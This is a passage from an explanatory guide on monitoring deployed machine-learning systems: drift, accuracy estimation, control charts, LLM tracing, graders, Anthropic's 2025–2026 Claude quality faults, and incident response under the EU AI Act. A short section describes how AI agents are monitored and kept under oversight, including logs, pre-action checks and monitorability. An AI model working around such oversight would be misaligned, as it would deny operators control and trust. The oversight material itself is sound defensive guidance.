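In a controlled experiment, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmless changes can set off a drift alarm. The researchers altered the internal numbers of two X-ray models in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. A monitor of the internal numbers detected all six alterations, while a monitor of the outputs detected none. The researchers also tested 30 ordinary changes to the images, such as blur and lower contrast. The shift in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the accuracy of the probabilities would fall, but other signals were better for other measures of harm.

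Losing accuracy without visible drift is more dangerous. If P(Y | X) changes but P(X) doesn't, new claims look like the old ones, so no test that uses only their details can detect the change. Solozobov simulated several kinds of drift in a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of indicators that didn't use outcomes detected covariate shift every time, but never detected concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to cause this kind of drift, since they try to make their claims look honest.

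Pullu and colleagues found the same with artificial data in which only P(Y | X) changed. Standard tests on single features missed the change in four of five families of datasets, and detected it in the fifth only because of a quirk in how that data was generated. MMD and similar tests detected it in all five when applied to the details and the outcomes together. The insurer can also test them together, but only once it has the outcomes.

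The visible change in the data may be too small to explain a model's loss of accuracy. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fraud model over four periods. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell by about a quarter, from 0.27 to 0.20. The steepest decline came when the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed constant, the lower fraud rate would have reduced F1 by about a tenth at most, so something else must have changed too.

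Detecting more drift doesn't necessarily improve a model. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested models that learn continuously from incoming data. More correct alarms correlated with more errors in 12 of 29 configurations, and with fewer errors in only two. These correlations don't establish cause, but they are a reason to judge a drift detector by its effect on the model's accuracy rather than by the number of changes it finds.

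### Checking a sample while outcomes are missing

The most dependable way to measure accuracy before all outcomes arrive is to obtain some of them early. The insurer can pick 100 flagged claims at random each month and ask investigators to settle them first. If 25 are fraudulent, precision is 25%, with a margin of error of 8.5 percentage points. A sample of this size is enough to detect a large drop in precision but not a small one.

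Kore and colleagues warn that the sample has to change as the data drifts. Suppose the insurer always checks 90 motor claims and ten household claims because that was once the mix. The model classifies 95% of motor claims and 80% of household claims correctly. If household claims grow to 40% of the total, the model's accuracy falls to 89%, but the insurer's sample still gives an estimate of 93.5%. The insurer can correct this by drawing a fresh random sample or by weighting the accuracy for each type of claim by its current share of the total.

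A team that can check only a few cases may prefer those that look least like the old data. Rabanser and colleagues used the classifier test to select such cases, then used the model's accuracy on them to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. This required labels for only between a thousandth and a hundredth of the full sample. The method works as an early warning, but it deliberately selects unusual cases, so the model's error rate on them can overstate its overall error rate.

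### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, they can be used to estimate its accuracy. Suppose a model classifies five cases and gives its chosen classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.95. The expected number of correct answers is their sum, 3.95, so the estimated accuracy is 3.95 / 5, or 79%. For the fraud model, the average score of the flagged claims estimates precision, and the sum of the scores of the unflagged claims estimates how many frauds the model has missed.

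This method, known as confidence-based performance estimation, can work under covariate shift if the probabilities are also accurate for the new kinds of cases. But many models are overconfident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends calibrating them first and argues that existing methods perform poorly when one class is much rarer than the other, as in fraud detection.

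The method fails under concept drift because the score depends only on the details of a claim, and those look the same as before. If precision falls from 25% to 18% because fraudsters have switched to claims that the model scores as honest, the average score of the flagged claims can still be 25%. Solozobov notes that the estimate typically becomes too optimistic just when an organisation most needs an accurate one. Monitoring the features that explain individual predictions is no substitute, as *FMMO* (2026) found that these can stay the same while performance declines.

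Another approach is to reweight old cases whose outcomes are known. If young drivers' share of claims has risen from 10% to 30%, the insurer counts each of their old claims three times and each of the others 0.78 times. If the model was right on 85% of young drivers' claims and 96% of the rest, its estimated accuracy falls from 94.9% to 92.7%. This calculation also assumes that P(Y | X) has not changed.

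A data fault can break that assumption even if customers' behavior hasn't changed. Leest and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the F1 score of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Reweighting assumes that the subscribers have changed, while optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the recorded data have changed and that the outcomes have not. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

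| What happened | Assume no loss of performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault recorded zero activity for half the rows | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was correct, but worse than doing nothing when the assumption was wrong. Neither method helped when both changes happened at once. An organisation therefore has to find out why its data changed before it can trust such an estimate.

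### Control charts

As outcomes arrive, the insurer has to decide whether a bad week reflects chance or a real decline. A control chart plots a measure over time, with a centre line at its usual value and limits it will rarely cross by chance. The limits are usually three standard errors ("three sigma") from the centre.

The model flags about 150 claims a week, and usually 25% of them are fraudulent. The standard error of this weekly precision is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 150), or 3.5 percentage points, so the lower limit is 25 − 3 × 3.5, or about 14%. If nothing changes, precision will fall below that limit by chance less than once in ten years.

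This chart catches a sudden collapse well but is slow to catch a moderate decline. If precision falls to 18%, the weekly figure will still be above 14% in most weeks. The chance of an alarm is about 12% a week, so the insurer will wait eight weeks for one on average.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart detects such a decline sooner because it adds up small shortfalls. The insurer takes the midpoint between the usual 25% and the 18% it wants to detect, which is 21.5%. Each week it calculates

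new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + 21.5 − this week's precision in per cent)

and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 9. In normal weeks precision is usually above 21.5%, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After a decline it grows.

| Week | Precision | Change in sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 17% | +4.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 20% | +1.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 16% | +5.5 | 14.0 |

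None of these weeks would set off the three-sigma chart, but the CUSUM chart raises an alarm in the fourth. With a limit of 9, it detects a fall to 18% after about three weeks on average and gives false alarms about as rarely as the three-sigma chart. The insurer can run both, using the three-sigma chart to detect collapses and the CUSUM chart to detect slow declines.

The weeks must be comparable. If investigators clear honest claims in days but need months to prove fraud, the latest weeks will always seem to have low precision. The insurer can wait until nearly all of a week's cases have closed, or compare every week at the same age, such as 60 days after the claims were flagged.

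An alarm doesn't prove that the model has become worse. If the fraud rate fell from 2% to 1.35%, precision would drop to 18% even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

### Selective labels

Some outcomes are never observed. An insurer, for example, learns a lot about the claims it investigates but little about the rest, so its records of outcomes are a biased sample. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

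Suppose a new scam adds 100 frauds a month and the model gives all of them low scores. Nobody investigates them, so the insurer records them as honest. The model still flags 650 claims a month, investigators still confirm 160 of them as frauds, and measured precision stays at 25%. But there are now 300 frauds a month instead of 200, so the model's true sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 53%. If the insurer retrains the model on these records, the model will learn to treat the new frauds as honest claims.

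The records can also show a pattern that doesn't exist. For example, two regions might each have 1,000 claims, 20 of them fraudulent. If investigators check a random 15% of claims in one region and 4% in the other, they will find, on average, about three frauds in the first and fewer than one in the second. A model trained on those results will score the first region as riskier. Investigators will then check more claims there, which will produce more records that seem to confirm the scores.

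As with the estimate of sensitivity, the remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged claims. With the scam, 140 of the 9,350 unflagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 40 before. If investigators check 200 a month, they will find about three frauds instead of one. One month's result is weak evidence, but over six months they would find about 18 frauds instead of five. At $50 per investigation, six months of checks cost $60,000, while the scam costs the insurer $200,000 a month.

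The insurer can use its investigators more efficiently by checking 10% of the claims just below the threshold and 1% of those far below it. Each fraud found in the first group counts as ten, and each in the second as 100. The resulting estimate of the number of frauds below the threshold is correct on average, but finding a single fraud in the second group changes it a lot.

When a system blocks cases, the organisation has to let a few through to learn what would have happened. The retailer's fraud checker stops about 200 orders a day. If the retailer accepts four of these a day at random, it will learn the outcome of about 120 a month. If half are fraudulent and an average order is worth 60 euros, the fraud will cost 3,600 euros a month. Teams in two of Leest and colleagues' focus groups already withheld action from a small share of cases. Others said that regulation or the risk to the business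 prevented this.

### Warnings that change the outcome

A model's warnings can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a hospital model warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without help. Nurses act on the warnings and prevent 20 of those 40 cases. The records show that 20 of the 100 patients deteriorated, so the model's precision appears to be 20%, although 40% of its warnings were correct. The more cases the nurses prevent, the lower the measured precision. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new version may learn that the warning signs are harmless.

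A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a bank charges a customer more interest because a model rates her as high-risk, the higher payments make her more likely to default, and the model looks more accurate than it was.

Drift tests can't correct for either effect, because the problem is in the recorded outcomes. Withholding warnings for a random group of patients would show what happens without them, but some of those patients could die. The hospital can instead use results from a silent trial as its baseline, since nobody acted on the model's outputs then. It can also introduce the warnings in a few wards at a time and compare patients who have similar scores in wards with and without warnings. In either case, it should record which patients received treatment because of a warning, so that analysts don't mistake a prevented emergency for a false alarm.

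## Monitoring language-model applications and agents in use

Investigators eventually determine whether most of the claims flagged by the insurer's fraud model are fraudulent. The retailer's customer-service assistant handles 50,000 conversations a month, and most of its answers are never confirmed as right or wrong. The retailer therefore has to record enough about each conversation to judge it later, and then decide which ones to judge and how.

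### What to record

The record of a conversation should include the versions of the model and of its instructions (the prompt), the documents the assistant looked up, every tool call with its result, the reply, the time taken and the cost. If failures double on a Tuesday, staff can immediately see from the versions whether the model or prompt changed on Monday night. The record should also include customers' reactions, such as a complaint, a repeated question or a request to speak to a person. These can arrive weeks later, so each conversation needs an identifier to link them to it.

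Like many assistants, the retailer's uses retrieval-augmented generation: software searches the company's help pages and passes the best matches to the model, which writes the answer. The trace below comes from a hypothetical run that ended in a complaint. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit by which suppliers charge.)

| Step | Time | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 s | Assistant version 4.2; a customer asks how long she has to return a kettle |
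| Tool call: order lookup | 0.3 s | One kettle, delivered on March 3 |
| Retrieval: help pages | 0.5 s | Best match is "Returns", last edited in 2023, which gives 60 days |
| Model call | 2.4 s | 2,100 tokens in, 60 out; the reply gives her 60 days |
| Added later | April 17 | She returns the kettle after 45 days, the warehouse refuses it, and she complains |

The return period is now 30 days. The order lookup worked, and the model correctly repeated the 60 days given on the retrieved page. The fault is in retrieval, which found an old page that someone should have deleted. To confirm this, an engineer can repeat the model call ten times with the current page in place of the old one. If every reply gives 30 days, the model needs no fixing. If the trace had shown the current page and the reply had still given 60 days, the fault would have been in generation, and tidying the help pages would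 not have fixed it.

Naveed and colleagues stress that teams need to measure retrieval and generation separately. If an assistant's search finds the right page for 90% of questions, and its model answers 98% of those correctly but always fails without the right page, the assistant gets 88% of all questions right. Perfect answers from the right pages would raise that only to 90%, while finding the right page for 98% of questions would raise it to 96%.

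A common measure of generation is faithfulness, the share of answers that the retrieved text supports. The kettle answer was wrong even though the retrieved page supported it. A model grader given only that page would pass the answer, so the grader also needs the current policy.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for records of how software runs. In its format, a trace consists of spans, each describing one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what to record about a call to a language model, including the model the application requested, the model that answered, the conversation identifier, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's version and the data source it used,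 and has standard names for tool calls and retrieval. The retailer can raise the agent's version number whenever it edits the prompt. OpenTelemetry later added an event for evaluations, in version 1.38 according to Greptime (2026), so a grader's verdict can be recorded alongside the conversation it concerns.

The conventions are usable but unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). In early December their status was still "Development", which means that names can change (Holloran, 2026, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*). Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field for the model's supplier, so a dashboard that looked only for the old name would have stopped finding new records. Suppliers are adopting the format anyway. In October 2026, Anthropic began a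 public beta that sends traces from its platform to customers' own monitoring tools (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

Suppliers can use the same field name for different quantities. They charge less for cached input, meaning text they have recently processed for the same customer, but they don't all count it the same way. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes cached ones and Anthropic's doesn't. For a call with 10,000 input tokens, 9,000 of them cached, OpenAI would report 10,000 and Anthropic 1,000. Under the convention, the field should hold the total, so the retailer has to add up Anthropic's figures. Spans should also cover automatic retries. If the first attempt fails and the span covers only the second, it will show a fast answer even though the customer waited 20 seconds.

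### Filters, graders, reviewers and complaints

An output filter is a rule or a small model that checks each reply before the customer sees it and can block it. Suppose five replies a month would disclose another customer's data. A filter that catches 90% of these would stop four or five disclosures a month. If it also wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless conversations, it would block about 100 of them. Staff who spend five minutes on each blocked conversation would spend about eight hours a month on these false alarms. That is a small workload when the acceptable number of disclosures is zero. A more vaguely defined filter that wrongly blocked 5% would send staff 2,500 harmless conversations a month.

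The other three methods find failures after the customer has seen them. The costs in the table are illustrative.

| Method | Delay | Monthly cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on every reply | None, if it works in time | Eight hours of staff time, plus computing | Failures nobody wrote a filter for; harm spread over several innocent-looking messages |
| Model grader on 10,000 conversations | Hours | 100 euros, at one cent each | Mistakes that also fool the grader, such as an answer based on an old policy |
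| Staff reading 200 conversations | Days | 17 hours | Most rare faults |
| Complaints | Days or weeks | Time to read and sort them | Mistakes that customers don't notice or that favour them |

Staff who read 200 random conversations have only an 18% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000. Complaints can come from any of the 50,000 conversations, so they can reveal such a fault. But the kettle customer didn't complain until 45 days after the wrong answer, and a customer who gets a refund she isn't owed is unlikely to complain at all.

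The methods work better together. Staff can follow a complaint to a trace, find the cause there, and then add a filter or grading criterion to detect the same fault in other conversations. They should also read conversations that the grader flagged as doubtful, but keep these apart from the random sample. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human checks among the open questions.

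### Combining a grader with human checks

Suppose the grader scores a random 10,000 of the month's conversations and fails 6.0% of them. Staff check a random 200 of these without seeing the grader's verdicts. They fail 18, or 9.0%, while the grader failed 13 of the same 200, or 6.5%. The grader is therefore too lenient by about 2.5 percentage points, and the retailer can add that to the grader's overall figure:

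corrected rate = grader's rate on all + (staff's rate on the sample − grader's rate on the sample)

which is 6.0% + (9.0% − 6.5%), or 8.5%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The correction for graders before release relied on error rates measured on an earlier set of answers. Here staff check this month's conversations, so it doesn't matter if the grader's errors have changed since then.

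The margin of error has two parts:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the grader's verdicts / 10,000 + variance of the differences / 200)

A difference is 1 if staff fail a conversation that the grader passed, −1 if they pass one that it failed, and 0 if the two agree. Suppose staff failed seven conversations that the grader passed and passed two that it failed. The variance of the differences is then 9/200 − 0.025², which is about 0.044, and the variance of the grader's verdicts is 0.06 × 0.94, which is about 0.056. The margin is 3.0 points, so the interval runs from 5.5% to 11.5%. Using only the 200 human verdicts, the retailer would get 9.0% with a margin of 4.0 points.

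Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 human checks. Having staff check 800 conversations would halve the margin of error to 1.5 points, while having the grader score all 50,000 would hardly change it. A better grader also reduces the margin. If the only disagreements were five conversations that staff failed and the grader passed, the margin with 200 checks would be 2.2 points. If the grader disagreed with staff on 21 of the 200, the margin would be 4.5 points, and the retailer would get a more precise estimate from the human checks alone. A refinement of the method avoids this problem by giving the grader less weight the more it disagrees with people.

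The sample has to be random. If staff check only conversations that ended in a complaint, they will overestimate how lenient the grader is.

### Agents and monitorability

Staff can correct a wrong answer the next day, but a mistaken payment may be hard to recover, so an agent needs checks that run before its tool calls take effect. The retailer's software can hold large refunds for a person to review, refuse a second refund on the same order, and stop a run after 20 tool calls. GovAI's *Visibility into AI Agents* recommends that the companies running agents keep activity logs and monitor the agents in real time, partly because users may not notice misbehaviour.

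Tracking cost can help operators find stuck agents. Suppose a normal run costs two cents, and a fault sends one run in 1,000 into a loop that costs two euros. The failure rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the monthly bill for 50,000 runs rises from 1,000 euros to about 1,100. Tracking the number of steps per run would expose the fault even sooner.

How well such checks work depends partly on how the agent is built. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A simple program can check every refund if the refund agent can act only through a tool that takes an order number, an amount and a reason, but if the agent can write its own database commands, a reviewer has to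 work out what each command did.

The AI Security Institute says that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. The retailer should therefore watch the refund tool more closely than the order lookup. The primer describes monitoring as a way to trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

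### The Claude faults of 2025

Anthropic took weeks to find faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025, even though it had tests, canary releases and user feedback. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, and customers use it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The three faults overlapped in time, and none involved a deliberate change to a model.

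The first began on August 5, when the system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could read much longer texts. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished on its own service and Google's on September 16.

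The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. From August 25, these servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to a question in English might contain Thai characters. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

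The third fault was the hardest to diagnose. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain settings and batch sizes, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Turning on debugging tools could also change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12 after users reported similar problems, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

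Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Symptoms differed between platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody connected them with that day's routine change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

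Averaging can hide such a fault. Suppose a model passes 90% of test questions on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall pass rate falls by 0.24 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take about 250,000 questions before the change and as many after it. If the trace records which kind of server answered, about 30 questions from each kind are enough. Usually only the supplier can make this comparison, because its customers can't see that field.

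Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and planned tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

### Claude Code in 2026

The three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 caused a similar episode, but in the product around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disliked the result, and the company reversed the decision on April 7.

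On March 26 Anthropic released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting it at every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had done things and repeated itself. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, since the software could no longer reuse cached text.

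The third change, on April 16, added an instruction to the prompt to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on April 20.

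According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users' reports, particularly specific examples that engineers could reproduce, made it possible to find and fix the faults. Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans to gradually release changes that might reduce quality, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

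### Changes by the supplier

A supplier may point a general model name at a newer version, or change its filters, hardware or software, without telling its business customers. Requesting a specific version prevents the switch to a newer one, and comparing the requested model with the one that produced the response can reveal a substitution. Neither step would have caught the 2025 faults, because the model version had not changed.

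The retailer can look for silent changes by sending the same test prompts every day and scoring the answers in the same way. Repeating the prompts keeps the difficulty constant, so the total stays fairly steady. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts always pass and the other ten pass half the time. The daily total then averages 95, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If nothing has changed, it falls to 90 only when all ten uncertain prompts fail on the same day, which happens about once in three years, so the retailer can treat 90 or fewer as a warning. The retailer should also track the length of answers, the number of refusals and the response time, since these can change while every answer still passes.

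Daily prompts are good at detecting changes that affect everyone, but they can easily miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, because there is a 45% chance that none of the 100 prompts will be affected. If the supplier's system keeps sending one user to the same server, a test that uses a single account may miss the fault for weeks or make it look as if it affects everyone. The retailer should therefore spread the prompts over several accounts and times of day.

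Test prompts must also be sent the same way as customers' messages. The 2026 changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. A firm whose programmers used Claude Code would have missed the problem if it had sent its test prompts through the API.

Waiting for the supplier to announce a problem is slower. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had found the causes and deployed fixes.

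### Personal data in logs

Customers tell an assistant their names and addresses, and sometimes that they need a refund because they have lost their job or fallen ill, so a complete log contains a lot of personal data. Instrumentation that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions does not record the text of prompts and replies unless a team turns that on. Holloran adds that an outside company's trace store probably has looser access controls than the retailer's own database. The retailer can keep the text in a separate store that few people can open, and put only a reference to it in the trace.

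Deleting conversation text early protects customers but destroys evidence. If the retailer had deleted conversations after 30 days, it could not have investigated the kettle complaint, which arrived after 45 days. It might keep the text for 90 days and the versions, costs and scores for longer.

Automatic redaction of names and addresses is useful but imperfect. If each of the 50,000 conversations contains one address and the software finds 99% of them, 500 remain every month. Redaction can also hide the failure the retailer most wants to find. If the software replaces every address with the word "address", a reviewer can't tell whether the assistant gave a customer her own address or someone else's. Replacing each address with its own code, and using the same code each time that address appears, solves this.

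Aggregation protects privacy better. Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use Claude, has a model summarise each conversation without identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and the system discards groups that are too small. Analysts see the descriptions without reading the conversations. With a similar system, the retailer could learn that 300 customers had asked about cracked kettles, but it would miss a single case of the assistant giving one customer another's address, because the system discards groups that small.

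To diagnose a single failure, someone usually has to read the conversation in which it occurred. With a "report a problem" button, a company can ask the customer for permission to read it and collect the kind of specific examples that Anthropic's engineers needed in both years.

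## Responding to a warning, and the reports the law requires

When a customer's report, a daily test prompt or a drift test produces a warning, the person on duty confirms that the problem is real, judges how serious it is and limits the harm. Engineers then look for the cause, correct it, test the correction and write down what happened. For some systems, EU law will also require a report to the authorities within days.

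### From the warning to the correction

Suppose an automatic check compares the retailer's refunds with its returns policy. At noon on a Tuesday, it lists nine refunds from that morning for sale items that the policy excludes. The retailer's limit is five forbidden refunds a month.

An analyst first confirms the warning by opening the nine orders. Two customers had received broken goods, for which the policy does allow a refund, so the check was wrong about them. The other seven refunds are real mistakes. At five a month, the retailer would expect one every six days, so seven in a morning can't be chance. If the possible harm is serious, the retailer should contain it before confirming the warning. For example, when someone suspects that the assistant has disclosed an address, the retailer should block account lookups and then investigate.

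Severity depends on how badly the harm affects each person, how many people it affects, whether staff can undo it and whether it is still going on. The retailer might use three levels.

| Level | Example | Who responds | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The assistant gives out another customer's address | Engineer on duty and privacy officer, at any hour | Block account lookups within 15 minutes |
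| Serious | Seven forbidden refunds in a morning | Engineer on duty, within the hour | Send refunds to staff |
| Minor | Replies take 12 seconds instead of ten | Owner of the measure, next working day | Look for the cause |

The seven refunds cost the retailer only 420 euros, at 60 euros each. The retailer still rates them as serious because the assistant continues to grant such refunds and customers may tell each other about it.

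To contain the problem, the retailer can roll back to an earlier version, restrict what the assistant can do, or hand its work to people. Rolling back makes sense if the fault began with a release, but this version has run without trouble for three weeks. The engineer therefore turns off the refund tool and lets the assistant keep answering questions. If the assistant normally issues 100 refunds a day and each takes a person five minutes, staff will spend about eight hours a day on refunds. Handling all 1,670 daily conversations would take about 17 people. Before changing anything else, the engineer saves a copy of the logs, settings and product data, because a repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

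To find the cause, she works back through the layers of the system that Naveed and colleagues distinguish. Nobody has changed the application, and the failures are spread evenly over the servers. The traces show that the agent looked up each item and checked the policy in the right order. The model applied the policy correctly to the information it received, but the lookup had returned an empty "final sale" field. She finds the fault in the data-preparation layer, where an overnight import that finished at 5:40 a.m. left this field empty for 1,200 items. The first forbidden refund followed at 6:12.

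The timing suggests the explanation but doesn't prove it, so she tests it in both directions. She repeats the seven conversations in the test environment with the field restored, and the assistant refuses all seven refunds. She then empties the field for seven other sale items, and the assistant grants the refunds.

The engineer repairs the import and changes the refund tool so that it passes a case to a person whenever the field is empty. She searches all refunds since 5:40 and finds 11 forbidden ones, four more than the check had listed. She then runs the full test set to see whether the new rule holds up legitimate refunds, and permanently adds the seven conversations to the set. The tool goes back into use for 10% of customers for a day and then for everyone.

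The record should contain the cause, the evidence for it, the customers affected, who decided what, and when each event happened. The fault began at 5:40, the warning came at noon, and the engineer turned off the tool at 12:30. Detection took 6 hours and 20 minutes of the total 6 hours and 50 minutes, so running the check every hour would help more than responding faster.

### The load of false alarms

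False alarms add up across routine checks as they do across drift tests. If the insurer runs 200 checks a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If a real fault occurs once a month and the checks catch all 12, only 1.6% of the year's 742 warnings will be real, and a run of 50 warnings has a 44% chance of being entirely false. At half an hour each, the false alarms take 365 hours a year. They also cause alert fatigue, in which staff become so used to false alarms that they may dismiss a real warning.

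The insurer can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter limit or by waiting for a second bad day. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that each day's results are independent and that a real fault shifts the measure by three standard errors for as long as it lasts.

| Rule for each check | False alarms a year | Average days to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One result beyond the 1% limit | 730 | 1.5 |
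| One result beyond a 0.1% limit | 73 | 2.6 |
| Results beyond the 1% limit on two days running | 7 | 3.8 |

Waiting for a second day removes 99% of the false alarms and delays detection by a little over two days. That delay is acceptable for a slow decline in precision but not for forbidden refunds. Waiting removes fewer false alarms if consecutive days aren't independent, for example because a holiday weekend distorts both.

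As with drift tests, the insurer can also run fewer checks, dropping first those whose warnings would not change what staff do. It can group related warnings too, so that when a late file disturbs 30 features, staff get one message that names the file.

Recording the outcome of every warning shows which checks waste time. If a check has gone off 20 times and nobody has needed to act, the insurer should change its limit or drop it. An exception is a check for something as serious as a disclosed address, where catching one real case may justify 20 false alarms.

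### When to retrain

Retraining helps when the relation between a case's details and its outcome has changed permanently and the organisation has enough correct outcomes from after the change, but other problems need other remedies.

| What happened | Better response | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A data feed broke | Repair the feed and score the cases again | The model learns from corrupted data |
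| The fraud rate doubled, but frauds look the same | Adjust the scores with the formula for label shift | Helps, but takes longer than the formula |
| Fraudsters adopted a new method, and investigators have confirmed hundreds of cases | Retrain | Helps |
| Fraudsters adopted a new method, and investigators have confirmed three cases | Write a rule for such claims and investigate more of them | Three cases are too few to learn from |
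| A storm tripled the number of honest claims for a week | Add staff and wait | The model adapts to a pattern that will soon disappear |

Recent data are the most relevant, but their outcomes are often incomplete. Suppose the insurer retrains on the last three months of claims, and investigators have so far confirmed only 60% of the frauds. The training data label the other frauds as honest, so the new model's scores are about 40% too low. A claim with a 4% chance of being fraudulent gets a score of 2.4%, just below the insurer's 2.5% threshold. Nobody investigates it, although an investigation would recover $80 on average and cost $50. Uninvestigated frauds, and emergencies that a warning helped to prevent, distort the outcomes in similar ways.

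A retrained model can be worse than the old one, so it needs the same tests and staged release as any other new version. A program that retrains the model every night and puts it straight into use skips these checks, so a fault in Monday's data can affect decisions on Tuesday.

Retraining can also have legal consequences. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a substantial modification of a high-risk system may require a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Changes that the provider foresaw in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Makers of medical devices can likewise get some updates approved in advance.

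### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's duties on logging, monitoring and incident reports apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys. When the Commission proposed the Act, it expected about 85% of AI systems to face none of the Act's requirements. The insurer's fraud model for motor and household claims isn't on the Annex III list, because the insurance entry covers only life and health insurance and the credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The retailer's assistant isn't high-risk either, though it has to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

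Suppose, however, that the retailer also buys a tool that ranks job applications. This tool is high-risk. Its supplier is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. According to the European Commission, after release deployers ensure human oversight and monitoring, providers run a post-market monitoring system, and both report serious incidents.

Article 12 requires the tool to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it worked and notice risks. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the 90 days the retailer chose for its chat logs would be too short for the hiring tool.

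Article 26 requires the retailer to monitor the tool according to the supplier's instructions and to pass on relevant information. If the retailer has reason to think that the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the supplier and the authorities.

Article 72 requires the supplier to actively collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use, and to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Customers hold much of that data, so the supplier needs contracts that let it obtain the data. It must also write a post-market monitoring plan and include it in the tool's technical documentation. The European Commission was originally supposed to issue a binding template for this plan. It proposed non-binding guidance instead because companies had called for flexibility, according to its *AI Omnibus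 Q&A session* (2026), a presentation to EU governments. The guidance, with a voluntary template, is due by September 2, 2027.

### Reporting a serious incident

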